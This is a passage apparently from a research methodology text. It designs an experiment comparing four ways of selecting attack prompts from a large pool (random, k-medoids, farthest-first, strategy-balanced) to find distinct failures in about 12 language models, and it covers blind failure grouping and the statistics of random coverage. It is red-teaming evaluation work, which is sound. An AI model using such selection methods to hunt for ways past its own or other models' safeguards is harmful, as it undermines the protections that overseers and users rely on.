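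2. Fix four selection methods in advance: random choice, k-medoids, farthest-first selection, and a strategy-balanced choice that draws the same number of prompts at random from each labeled strategy. Give each method the same budgets, for example 100, 250 and 500 prompts.
3. Run the geometric methods twice, once with embeddings of the text and once with embeddings of an explanation of how each prompt works, the approach of the PIPETTE study.
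4. Run every prompt in the pool five times on each of about 12 models that played no part in writing the attacks, labeling them or tuning the methods. This takes 1.2 million runs, after which the experimenters can score any selection by looking up its results.
5. Count the distinct failures that each selection finds on each model.

The last step, counting failures, needs the most care. Counting them with the embedding used to choose the prompts, or with the strategy labels used to balance them, would unfairly favor the method that relied on that embedding or those labels. Instead, two reviewers should group the failing prompts by how they work, without seeing the earlier labels or knowing which method selected each prompt. The experimenters could check the reviewers' judgment on a sample of the groups by training an open-weight model to resist one prompt from a group and testing whether the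 others in that group also stop working.

Random choice needs no simulation. If the pool has *N* prompts, and $m_j$ of them reveal failure *j*, then *n* random prompts find on average about

$$\sum_j \left(1-\left(1-\frac{m_j}{N}\right)^n\right)$$

distinct failures. With 500 prompts from a pool of 20,000, a failure that 200 prompts reveal has a 99% chance of turning up, and one that only 10 prompts reveal has a 22% chance. The methods can therefore differ only on the rarer failures, and a pool without many of them would make every method look equally good.

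The number of models matters more than the number of prompts, since a method may do well on one model by luck. Suppose farthest-first selection finds five more failures than random choice on average, and this difference has a standard deviation of six across models. The standard error is 3 with four models, which is too large to be confident of any advantage, and 1.7 with 12 models. Some of the models should be weak enough to fail often, because all four methods may find no failures on very robust ones.

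The experimenters should also record how well each selection estimates the failure rate over the pool, using cell weights for the geometric methods. In theory, k-medoids should be better at estimating this rate than at finding distinct failures, and farthest-first selection should be better at finding distinct failures. If explanation embeddings help and text embeddings don't, the distance measure is the main obstacle. If the strategy-balanced choice finds as many failures as farthest-first selection, testers with good strategy labels don't need the geometric methods.
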